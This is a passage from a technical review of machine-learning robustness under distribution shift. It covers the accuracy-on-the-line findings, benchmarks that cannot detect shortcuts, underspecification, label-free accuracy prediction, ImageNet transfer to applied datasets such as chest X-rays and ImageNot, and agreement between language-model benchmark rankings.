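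| Task | ERM, same period | ERM, later | EWC, later | CORAL-T, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a school yearbook photograph | 98.0 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 77.5 |
| Land use from a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.0 | 49.4 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 57.3 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 62.1 | 78.0 |
| Category of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 70.1 |
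| Field of a research paper from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 | 42.3 |

The two hospital tasks use the same collection of records, and both take diagnoses and treatments as input. Yet EWC was better than ERM at predicting a return to hospital and much worse at predicting death, while CORAL-T showed the reverse pattern. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because ERM's score for deaths varied by about nine points between runs. Still, no method was consistently better than ERM across the six tasks.

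Accuracy does not always fall steadily as the test data get further from the training years. Models trained on yearbook photographs from before 1970 did better on photographs from 1991–1996 than on ones from 1981–1986. The drop on satellite images is much smaller than the 16-point gap in WILDS, whose images come from the same source. But the WILDS training data end before 2013 rather than in 2015, and its score is for the worst region.

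### Tables of data

Many practical predictions are made from tables with a row for each patient or customer. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) compared methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* and found that accuracy under shift rose roughly in line with ordinary accuracy. Methods designed for robustness could narrow the gap between the two, but they lowered ordinary accuracy, so a narrower gap does not necessarily mean better predictions under shift.

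The size of the gap was strongly related to the change in the proportion of the two labels. Such a change can lower accuracy even for a model that doesn't use its inputs. A model that always predicts that patients will not return to hospital is 90% accurate where 10% return and 80% accurate where 20% do.

Newer models can be hard to compare with these results because the test setups differ. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tests TabPFN v2, a pretrained model for tables, on three TableShift datasets, but limits each to 50,000 rows. It also uses six settings from another benchmark, WhyShift, some of which change the labelling rule as well as the inputs. When a test changes a table's columns, the paper measures robustness by the relative change in score, much like the ratio Laugros and colleagues used for corruptions.

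### Pretraining and newer network designs

Hölzl and colleagues also used Camelyon17 to test their network, which has built-in handling of rotated images. They trained it from scratch on PCam, an older set of tissue patches from two hospitals. It beat a standard network by 1.8 points on PCam and 2.25 points on Camelyon17. It was still ahead on images from new hospitals, but its lead was hardly larger there than on ordinary test data, so this is little evidence of extra robustness.

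The amount of training data probably explains why the same design did worse than the standard one on ImageNetV2. Across nine datasets, the design's advantage shrank as the training set grew, and Hölzl and colleagues estimate that it disappears at about 267,000 pictures. PCam has slightly fewer, and ImageNet has over a million. Pretraining on ImageNet also removed the advantage on PCam, where the standard network scored 90.4% and the new design 90.0%. These scores are for ordinary PCam patches, so they don't show which pretrained network would do better at a new hospital.

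Pretraining causes a further problem for tests over time. The news headlines in Wild-Time end in 2018, and the pretraining data of a 2026 language model probably cover most of the events behind them. Fine-tuning the model only on headlines up to 2015 therefore doesn't ensure that the later ones describe events new to it. A fair test needs headlines from after the model's pretraining cutoff.

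## When ordinary test accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

If ordinary test accuracy predicts accuracy under shift, a developer who only wants the best model can choose the one with the highest ordinary score, without paying to collect and label photographs from new cameras or slides from new hospitals. A shifted test would add little to the ranking, though it would still show how much accuracy the model will lose. Models rank in nearly the same order on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, but with lower accuracy. Recht and colleagues designed ImageNetV2 to differ from ImageNet as little as possible, so this pattern may not hold for larger shifts.

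### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern under many other shifts. They tested more than 3,000 models, ranging from vision transformers to nearest neighbours, which labels a picture according to the most similar training pictures. For each shift, they plotted every model's accuracy on the shifted test against its accuracy on the ordinary test. Both axes use the probit scale, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ, which maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 98% to about 2. The table gives the share of the variation that a straight line explains.

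| Training data | Shifted test | Models | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects, computer-drawn objects | different lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
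| FMoW satellite images | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained on ImageNet | new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 kept the same linear relationship when models varied in size, settings, length of training or amount of training data (from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10).

Theory had not predicted this. The usual guarantees have the form

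$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f)-\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)|\le d(D,D')$$

where D is the training distribution, D′ the shifted one, and d a measure of the distance between them. If the distance is 0.2, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy could score anything from 70% to 100% under shift. The guarantee predicts the shifted score precisely only when the two scores are nearly equal. The lines that Miller and colleagues found are precise even where the scores differ a lot.

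A fit of 0.99 across models that range from very weak to very strong can overstate how well the line predicts differences between models of similar accuracy. Suppose shifted scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.03 on the probit scale. If the line's predictions for the models have a standard deviation of 0.5, the line explains 99.6% of the variation. If the predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.03, it explains half. A developer choosing among the top few entries on a leaderboard is closer to the second case.

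Pretraining on other data sometimes changes the line that relates ordinary test accuracy to accuracy under shift. Models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or FMoW stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch, but on iWildCam they followed a different one. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's photographs show animals and objects from more angles than the wildlife cameras do. This would help with a new camera but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

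ImageNet models that had no training on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy going from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 than the usual line predicts. This suggests that some of the usual drop comes from fitting peculiarities of CIFAR-10. The models still lost some accuracy, so the CIFAR-10.2 images are probably a little harder too.

### Shifts without a clear trend

In Camelyon17, the tumour dataset in WILDS, accuracy at the training hospitals does not precisely predict accuracy at a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% at the new one. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed this spread, but strongly altering the training images reduced it considerably.

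Some of the spread may arise because the test set's patches come from only ten slides. Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with altered copies of a few pictures. Scores under shift then varied much more between models, but filling the training set with near copies had a much smaller effect. Zhou and colleagues had found the same problem with HANS pairs built from one template.

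The linear relationship between ordinary test accuracy and accuracy under shift is also weak for some CIFAR-10-C corruptions. The linear fit explains only 44% of the variation for Gaussian noise, compared with 99% for fog. The trends are clearer on ImageNet-C, but nobody has established why.

### How a straight line can arise

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of the trend. There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each example is a list x of d numbers. In training, x equals yμ plus random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, so μ is the signal that separates the classes. The shift changes both:

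$$\mu'=\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta,\qquad \sigma'=\gamma\sigma$$

The signal shrinks or grows by the factor α and moves by an amount β in a random direction Δ, while the noise changes by the factor γ. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts class 1 when θᵀx is positive. Its ordinary accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_D=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

Substituting the shifted values and applying the inverse of Φ gives

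$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights line up with the random direction Δ. In many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so $\theta^\top\Delta/\|\theta\|$ is typically about 1/√d. With 100,000 numbers per example, that is about 0.003, so every classifier lies almost exactly on the line. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7% ordinary accuracy gets 91.9% under shift, and one with 84.1% gets 75.8%.

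The argument holds only if Δ is unrelated to the classifier. Someone who knows the models can choose a direction for Δ that hurts some of them more than others, as with adversarial examples. Pretraining data can also contain information about the shift, which would put a pretrained model above the line.

The trend also requires the noise to keep the same relative size across features. In an invented example, a strong feature averages 1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint feature averages 0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses either feature alone gets 84.1% right. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to both features, the classifier that uses the strong feature still gets 81.4%, while the one that uses the faint feature falls to 57.8%. If the added noise is instead proportional to each feature's own standard deviation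 (0.5 and 0.05), both classifiers get 81.4% and the trend holds.

Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding noise with the same covariance as the pictures, so the noise was strongest where the pictures vary most. The line then explained 93% of the variation, up from 44%. This result fits the theory but doesn't establish why fog gives a clean line, a question they leave open.

### When better ordinary accuracy means worse accuracy under shift

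A large study by Wenzel and colleagues found some datasets with no clear relationship between ordinary test accuracy and accuracy under shift, but none where accuracy under shift fell as ordinary accuracy rose. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) argues that such cases exist and that researchers missed them because they tested too narrow a range of models.

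Their main experiment uses Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer with ten further seeds for one to ten passes through the data. This produced 1,000 ordinary models. They also trained sets of 24 final layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features:

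$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

Here $h$ is the frozen network's description of picture $x$, and the gradient $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ shows which parts of that description most affect the output of final layer $g_i$. The penalty is large when two final layers are sensitive to the same parts.

For nearly every pretraining seed, the ordinary models with higher accuracy at the training hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. The pattern was hard to see because these models differed so little in accuracy at the training hospitals, but it was obvious among the 24,000 more varied models. Accuracy at the training hospitals and at the new one rose together up to a point, after which further gains at the training hospitals came with losses at the new one.

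When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, with all ten pretraining seeds on one graph, the inverse pattern disappeared. The models had similar ordinary accuracy but widely varying accuracy under shift, so the points formed a vertical line, as in the earlier study.

Few developers would train 24 final layers to disagree with each other, so these models are weak evidence of how often the trade-off affects ordinary practice. They do show that a classifier using the same frozen features could perform better at the new hospital, and that choosing by ordinary accuracy would miss it. The inverse pattern also appeared with standard training methods on four of five other datasets. On Wild-Time's research papers and on Waterbirds, where the background usually indicates the type of bird, the training pass with the best ordinary accuracy was often not the one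 with the best accuracy under shift.

Wrong labels in the training data can produce a similar reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels together with many irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy negative. A model can fit a mislabelled example only by using details unrelated to the task, and relying on those details can cause errors once they change.

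### Benchmarks that cannot detect a shortcut

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found, as did the WILDS researchers, that ERM often does as well on out-of-distribution benchmarks as methods designed to remove shortcuts. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the benchmarks, though it could also mean that shortcuts rarely do much harm. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, which correlate with the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears.

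The basic requirement is a comparison between two models. Let $f_{\text{core}}$ use only the features that belong to the task, and let $f_{\text{all}}$ use everything that helps in training. A test can reward avoiding the shortcut only if

$$\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f_{\text{core}})>\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f_{\text{all}})$$

A shift that only weakens the shortcut may not be enough. Suppose an animal's shape and the background are equally good clues in training, each averaging 1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three linear classifiers as the background becomes less reliable.

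| Weight on the background, relative to shape | Training conditions | Background half as informative | Background uninformative | Background reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 81.4 | 67.3 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 85.6 | 76.0 | 50.0 |

When the background is half as informative, the classifier that ignores it comes last, and a researcher would conclude that robust methods don't work. Accuracy in this column is highest at a moderate background weight, so it rises and then falls, as it did on Camelyon17. Ignoring the background beats weighting both clues equally only once the background has lost about 59% of its strength. When the background is uninformative or reversed, the ranking is the opposite of the ranking by ordinary test accuracy.

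Salaudeen and colleagues then audited widely used datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line, so they consider those datasets misspecified for testing whether a model avoids shortcuts. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and spurious correlations were found in CivilComments using the same framework. *Better Benchmarks* recommends benchmarks without accuracy on the line and warns against averaging results across datasets with and without it. For future benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for events that break an old correlation, such as a pandemic.

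A benchmark that is misspecified for one purpose can still be useful for another. A wildlife team can use iWildCam to estimate how a model will do on next year's cameras, whether or not those cameras break a shortcut. The presence or absence of a line is also an imperfect sign of misspecification. If all the models in a plot rely on the background to a similar degree, they may fall on a neat line even though a model that relied on it less would have done better. Camelyon17 has no line, but part of its scatter probably comes from having so few slides.

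A linear trend across a whole test set can also hide opposite trends within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched popular benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test set. Overall accuracy can still rise in such cases. For example, if each extra point of ordinary accuracy comes with a drop of half a point on 55% of the examples and a gain of 2.5 points on the rest, accuracy on the whole test set rises by 0.85 points.

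A search through many examples will turn up some groups like this by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the groups were semantically coherent. In a hospital, such a group might be one type of patient for whom models with higher ordinary test accuracy perform worse.

### Equal ordinary scores, different behaviour

In the background example, a model needs the shortcut to do well on the ordinary test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure. Its example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the picture doesn't show, so the most accurate model on such data has to use them.

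Underspecification is a different problem, in which a training procedure could return many models with almost the same ordinary accuracy, some of which would behave well in use and some badly. If every goldfish in the training set is in a bowl, a network that recognizes the fish and one that recognizes the bowl get the same score. Ordinary testing can't tell them apart, and which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

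Telling the two problems apart requires training the same model several times. In a structural failure, one would expect every copy to have the same defect and lose about the same amount under shift. With underspecification, the copies score alike on ordinary data and differ from each other on stress tests, which are tests designed to check a particular behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds:

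- A stratified test compares performance across groups within the ordinary data, such as people with different skin types.
- A shifted test measures average performance on changed data. ImageNet-C and ObjectNet are examples.
- A contrastive test changes individual inputs and checks how the output responds, much as contrast sets do.

They applied this procedure to image recognition, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records, and found underspecification in all of them. The 100 BERT runs that scored alike on MNLI but very differently on HANS are another example.

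The remedy also differs. If a model needs a shortcut to get the best ordinary accuracy on the available data, a developer who wants to avoid the shortcut has to accept a lower score or collect other data. If training is underspecified, there is a model that behaves correctly and has the same ordinary score, and a stress test can help to find it. D'Amour and colleagues therefore suggest that requiring the right behaviour need not reduce ordinary accuracy.

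Differences between seeds matter much less on sets such as ImageNetV2, where nearly all models lie close to the line.

### Question answering

Language tests also include both patterns. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) studies SQuAD, in which a model answers questions about a passage. It scores answers by F1, which combines precision P, the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer, with recall R, the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave:

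$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Miller and colleagues list SQuAD among the datasets where researchers built new test sets and found linear trends like those for images. SQuAD answers are scored with F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "Norman conquest of England" and a model answers "Norman conquest", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

Ordinary test accuracy can fail to predict accuracy on deliberately misleading passages. Clark and colleagues tested a learned mixture with a penalty, which raised the score on Adversarial SQuAD but lowered it on ordinary SQuAD. A ranking by ordinary score would therefore have put that model below the one it beat on Adversarial SQuAD.

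The severity of the shift may explain the difference. In a review of published results, Teney and colleagues found that models with higher ordinary test accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under shift on three natural language inference benchmarks, whose test sets target known shortcuts. In their question-answering experiments, which involved milder shifts, the two accuracies tended to rise together.

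### Predicting accuracy without labels

The line is useful for predicting a model's accuracy only after someone has drawn it, which takes labelled examples from the new source. A hospital that has scans but no labels needs another method. One approach, average thresholded confidence, uses how confident a model is in its answers. Researchers first find a confidence threshold t on ordinary labelled data such that the share of examples above it matches the model's accuracy. They then apply the same threshold to n unlabelled examples from the new source:

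$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{confidence}(x_i)>t]$$

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on the ordinary scans, and its confidence exceeds t on 90% of them. If its confidence exceeds t on only 75% of the new scans, the method predicts 75% accuracy on those. The method overestimates accuracy when the model is confident but wrong, as CLIP often is on corrupted pictures.

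Another approach that needs no labels uses agreement, the share of examples on which two models give the same answer. Agreement on shifted data tends to have a linear relationship with agreement on ordinary data when accuracy does, and usually doesn't otherwise. A developer can therefore use unlabelled data to check whether accuracy is likely to follow a line and to estimate that line.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most methods ranked models well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier studies had relied mainly on corruptions, which made the methods look more dependable than they are. The comparison excluded methods that require training additional models.

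This is another case where success on corruptions did not carry over to new photographs. When accuracy under a natural shift is known to rise linearly with ordinary accuracy, as with ImageNetV2, a developer who only needs to rank models can use ordinary accuracy. On Camelyon17, ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy at the new hospital, so a small labelled sample from that hospital is probably a safer basis for a decision than a prediction made without labels.

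### Which test sets separate models

Models trained on the same data rank in mostly the same order on re-collected test sets such as ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2, and on later satellite images, as they do on the ordinary test set. These sets are mainly useful for measuring how much accuracy drops. Models with similar ordinary scores are separated by sets where a useful training clue fails, such as HANS, and by sets that expose differences ordinary testing does not reveal, such as CIFAR-10 images with added noise or slides from a new hospital.

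Test sets that distinguish between models don't all rank them the same way. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark for spurious correlations often do poorly on another, and that some of these benchmarks don't meaningfully measure a method's performance. They advise practitioners to choose the method that does best on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. For example, a hospital worried that a model relies on chest drains would learn more by testing it on X-rays without drains than by looking at results on photos of birds against unusual backgrounds.

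## How far these test sets move a learning problem in the task hierarchy

Liao and colleagues use the task hierarchy, which arranges tasks from narrow to broad, to judge how similar a benchmark is to someone's own learning problem. They point out that test sets such as ImageNet-C, HANS and WILDS change the distribution of the data but otherwise stay very close to the original learning problem. Moving from labelling ImageNet photographs to segmentation, in which a model marks the outline of each object, is a much larger change. They generally expect progress to transfer better between learning problems that are closer together.

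If they are right, gains should carry over easily among the test sets built around ImageNet and less easily to data such as chest X-rays. The evidence only partly fits this.

### What each test set changes

Strictly speaking, every new test set creates a new learning problem. The table shows which parts of the problem change. For comparison, it also includes CheXpert and ImageNot, which move the problem further.

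| Test set | Inputs | Label set | Labelling rule | Metric | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | same photographs, altered pixels | same | same | error relative to AlexNet's | same |
| Corrected ImageNet labels | same photographs | same | new; some pictures have several right labels | accuracy on the new labels | same |
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs from Flickr | same | same, with new workers | same | same |
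| ObjectNet | new photographs, varied viewpoint and background | 113 of the 1,000 classes | same class names | accuracy on the shared classes | same |
| HANS | sentences from templates | two labels instead of three | same | accuracy on each half | same (MNLI) |
| Camelyon17 (in WILDS) | slides from a new hospital | same | same | same | its own |
| CheXpert | chest X-rays | 14 medical findings | new | ranking of scans | new |
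| ImageNot | web pictures | 1,000 new classes | captions instead of human labellers | same | new |

ImageNet-C stays closest to its original test set, since it changes only the pixels and the scoring. The fair comparison for ObjectNet is with ImageNet accuracy on the classes the two datasets share.

HANS moves further from MNLI. Its sentences come from templates, and it merges the neutral and contradiction labels, so a model that calls every neutral pair a contradiction loses no points. Entailment still means the same thing, so HANS belongs under natural language inference. But it could also go under a narrower task, such as inference when the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and the hierarchy doesn't determine which placement is right.

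Each WILDS dataset is a separate learning problem with its own shift between training and test data. In Camelyon17, the new hospital is close to the training hospitals, but Camelyon17 itself is far from ImageNet and even further from Py150, a dataset of computer programs. Training and test data are therefore close within each dataset, but WILDS as a whole covers problems that are far apart. SwAV helped with tumours but not with wildlife, so it failed to transfer between two distant problems.

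In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) list five things that at least some earlier test sets shared with ImageNet: the underlying images, their source (Flickr), the classes, how people labelled the images, and the trained models. They call the stable rankings on ImageNetV2 a form of internal validity, because the rankings show only that a result repeats under similar conditions. The same rankings are evidence of external validity under Liao and colleagues' definition, because ImageNetV2 is a second dataset.

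### An order without distances

The hierarchy shows which tasks are part of broader ones, but not how far apart two learning problems are. ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet all represent the same task, so they occupy the same place in the hierarchy. Yet a ResNet-50 loses about 37 points of accuracy on ImageNet-C, models typically lose 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2, and Salaudeen and Hardt cite drops of 40–45% on ObjectNet.

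Progress also differs between test sets for the same task. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* evaluates nearly 100 vision models on pictures of household objects from around the world. Progress on ImageNet brought up to 2.5 times more improvement on standard generalization benchmarks than on these geographic shifts.

Counting the steps between two learning problems in the hierarchy would not reliably measure how far apart they are, because people can draw the hierarchy differently. Liao and colleagues list the similarity of datasets and the similarity of tasks as open problems. One of their examples is the transformer, a network design that researchers first tested on translation and later used for speech, images and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Translation and reinforcement learning look far apart in a hierarchy arranged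 by subject, but researchers can pose both as turning one sequence into another.

Numerical measures capture part of what the hierarchy leaves out. For instance, the minimal sample distance and the Fréchet inception distance compare the features of two sets of pictures. But Liao and colleagues note that knowing a statistical distance isn't the same as knowing that moving from simulation to reality is usually harder than moving from one place to another. Measures of the inputs also miss changes to the labels or the metric. For example, the corrected ImageNet labels apply to the same photographs, so the distance between the inputs is zero, yet the old score predicts the new one less well among the best models.

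### Other pictures from the web

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8% on 12 other image datasets, including images of food, birds, cars, aircraft, textures and scenes. The table shows the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other datasets.

| How the network learned the new dataset | Correlation |
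|---|---|
| New final classifier only, with the ImageNet features fixed | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.96 |
| From scratch, all 12 datasets | 0.55 |
| – five datasets with more than 10,000 training pictures | 0.86 |
| – seven smaller datasets | 0.29 |

In the first two rows, a better network could have done well because of its design or because of what it had learned from ImageNet. Training from scratch rules out the second explanation. Designs that scored higher on ImageNet still scored higher on the larger datasets, but on the small ones the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

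The correlation of 0.99 holds only for networks trained on ImageNet in the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues used publicly available versions of the networks with fixed features, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four training choices, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and label smoothing, which trains it to be slightly less than certain. The four choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but on the other datasets the gap between the usual and the best settings was about as large as the gap between the worst and best networks.

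Learning problem transfer was nearly perfect across network designs, but algorithm transfer failed for training choices that slightly improved ImageNet accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole network made these choices matter much less.

### Scans, leaves and wildlife

In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They trained 16 network designs and measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with a given finding above a random X-ray without it. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and AUC was 0.08 for networks trained from scratch and 0.06 for networks pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining still raised AUC by about 0.016 on average.

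With only 16 networks, a measured correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.55. The pretrained networks were also hard to rank, because their AUCs ranged only from 0.853 to 0.866 and each had a margin of error of about 0.013. The result for networks trained from scratch is more informative. Their AUCs ranged from 0.814 to 0.866, so the designs did differ, and ImageNet accuracy did not predict the differences.

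Ke and colleagues suspect that some newer designs fit ImageNet too closely. EfficientNet, MobileNet and MNASNet came partly from automated searches for high ImageNet accuracy, and they typically did worse on the X-rays than older designs such as DenseNet. However, one EfficientNet had the highest score of all the pretrained networks.

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to recent designs, on six datasets collected for practical purposes. They tuned each network's settings extensively. The table covers only networks with at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The slope is the number of points gained on the new dataset, on a scale of 0 to 100, for each extra point on ImageNet.

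| Dataset | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Animals in wildlife cameras | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Melanoma in photographs of skin | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Early gains on ImageNet, from AlexNet to VGG, carried over to these datasets, but learning problem transfer then weakened on four of the six, where later ImageNet gains brought little or no improvement.

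A plateau can also mean that a dataset has become too easy. That probably explains the plateau on the satellite images, where most networks scored above 99%, but it doesn't explain the one on the eye scans. Fang and colleagues' best entry scored 0.896 on the final test of a public eye-scan competition. The winning team scored 0.927 with a single network whose design Fang and colleagues had also tried, but the winners used extra data, altered the training images in more varied ways and made other changes to the training.

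A dataset's resemblance to ImageNet was a poor predictor of how well progress on ImageNet carried over to it. Progress carried over better to microscope images of proteins than to photographs of leaves, even though the leaf photographs look far more like ImageNet's pictures.

Fang and colleagues suggest that the source of the pictures matters. All 12 datasets in the earlier study came from the web, like ImageNet, while these six did not. The six are also further from ImageNet by Fréchet inception distance. Differences in dataset size, number of classes and network size did not seem to explain the results. The six datasets also had something in common that ImageNet accuracy did not measure. A network's average score on the other applied datasets helped predict its result on each one except the satellite images, even after accounting for its ImageNet accuracy.

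### ImageNot

To build ImageNot, Salaudeen and Hardt chose 1,000 nouns that are not ImageNet classes, such as "cleats" and "batter", and took 1,000 pictures for each from LAION-5B, a collection of captioned web images. They selected the pictures by using a language model to compare the captions with the noun's dictionary definition. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network trained to tell ImageNot pictures from ImageNet pictures was right 97% of the time.

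They then trained nine designs, including AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and a vision transformer, from scratch on ImageNot. They knew the ImageNet ranking and could have been tempted to keep tuning until it reappeared, so they gave every design the same tuning budget and agreed to widen the search only if some design failed to train.

The nine designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Their progress relative to AlexNet was also nearly the same. For design i with accuracy $a_i$, this is

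$$\frac{a_i}{a_{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

On ImageNet, accuracy rose from about 57% for AlexNet to 85% for the best design, a ratio of 1.49. On ImageNot it rose from about 40% to 60%, a ratio of 1.5. Across all nine designs, the ratios on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

This is strong evidence that ImageNet's peculiar classes and careful labels were not necessary for the progress made on it. It doesn't contradict the results on X-rays and leaves, because ImageNot's pictures still come from the web, the similarity that Fang and colleagues consider important. The nine designs also cover a wide range, and almost any large image dataset would probably rank AlexNet last. The applied datasets showed a plateau among networks above 70% on ImageNet, where the differences are smaller.

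### Rankings of language models

Language models offer another test of whether closer problems transfer better. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026; first posted in 2025) compares 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. It measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ.

For the models as released, τ averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order on average. Benchmarks of the same kind often agreed no better than benchmarks of different kinds. For example, τ was 0.55 between the two mathematics benchmarks but averaged 0.64 between mathematics and commonsense reasoning benchmarks.

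Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to some models having trained on more material that resembles a given test. They therefore fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training data before testing it on that benchmark. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the average τ reached 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order on average. The two mathematics benchmarks now agreed more with each other (τ = 0.84) than with any other kind of benchmark, but in the other categories, benchmarks of the same kind still agreed little more than benchmarks of different kinds. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on two mathematics benchmarks, using a method that needs no training data.

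These rankings are useful to someone who plans to fine-tune a model, but someone who will use a model as released needs the original rankings, in which preparation is a real advantage.

Benchmarks can also agree closely because the models being compared range from very weak to very strong. Epoch AI, a research organization, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17, and benchmarks on different subjects agree nearly as much as those on the same subject. It warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks with results from many years, since a 2025 model scores higher than a 2019 model on almost any test.

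*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) raises the same concern about replacing exams written in the local language with translated ones. Across 29 models, the two kinds of exam sometimes agreed closely (τ up to 0.89). Strong models do well on most tests, so this agreement doesn't show that a translated exam measures what the local one does. The study therefore also tests whether scores on the translated exam predict anything beyond a model's size and its general ability in the language.

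### Why robustness gains can fail nearby

Network designs keep their ranking on ImageNot, even though its classes differ from ImageNet's and its labels are unchecked. This seems hard to reconcile with the finding that effective robustness to corruptions barely predicts effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (a correlation of 0.24), although both of those tests use ImageNet's own classes.

Part of the answer is that a trend across all models mostly reflects general ability, which effective robustness is designed to remove. Suppose model i scores $g_i+u_i$ on one test and $g_i+v_i$ on another, where g is general ability and u and v are unrelated strengths that matter on only one test. If u and v vary equally, the correlation between the two scores is

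$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_u^2}$$

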